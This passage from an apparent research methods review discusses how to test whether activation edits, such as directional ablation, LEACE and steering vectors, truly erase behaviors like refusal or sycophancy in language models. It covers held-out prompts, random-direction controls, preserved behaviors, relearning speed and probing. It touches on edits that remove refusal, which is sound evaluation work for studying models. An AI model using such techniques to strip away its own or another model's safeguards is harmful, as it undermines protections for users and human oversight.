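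Difference-in-means edits avoid this particular problem. The second coordinate has the same average for both classes, so the difference in means has no component along it. Directional ablation and LEACE move points only along that difference, which is horizontal here, so the output does not change. The risk is greater when researchers choose a direction because it changes the output.

### Tests of behavioral erasure

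Researchers who claim that an edit has removed a behavior should first show that the claim holds on new prompts. A random split of one dataset is a weak test because both halves share the same topics and phrasing. Some prompts should therefore come from other sources and include long conversations. Researchers should also report changes prompt by prompt. If refusals fall from 50 to 40 out of 100, the edit may have stopped 10 refusals, or stopped 30 and caused 20 new ones. Buchan's steering vector, for example, had very different effects under a casual prompt and a neutral one.

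Controls should show whether the chosen direction matters, and one random direction is not enough to do that. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) added back a particular direction to repair the damage from deleting part of a model, which restored 8.0 percentage points of performance. Adding 22 random directions of the same length restored 6.8 points on average, with a standard deviation of 6.8, so the particular direction was no better than many random ones at that strength. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) similarly compares each deletion with disturbances of the same size in the same place.

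A direction already known to affect behavior is also useful as a control. If the same procedure cannot change the model's output along that direction, a failure along the new one is weak evidence that the new one has no effect. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) also requires that adding the direction produce the behavior and that deleting it suppress the behavior, which together are stronger evidence than either result alone.

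Researchers should also decide in advance which behaviors the edit must preserve, and choose ones close to the target. Examples are warning users about danger after an edit against refusal, and agreeing with users who are correct after an edit against sycophancy. General exams such as MMLU can fail to detect damage to these behaviors. In the experiments with persona vectors, refusals changed much more than exam scores.

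In the last test, relearning, researchers keep the edit in place, fine-tune the model on a few examples of the behavior, and measure how quickly it returns. The best comparison is a similar model that never had the behavior. If the edited model relearns the behavior much faster than the comparison model learns it, the edit probably left most of the underlying mechanism intact. If no such comparison model exists, the speed of relearning is harder to interpret.

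Probes can then help explain how the behavior came back. Fel and colleagues distinguish three cases. If the concept has moved to another direction, the original probe fails but a new linear probe works. If it remains only in nonlinear form, only a nonlinear probe works. If it is gone from the layer, every probe fails, and researchers should look for it at other layers and token positions.
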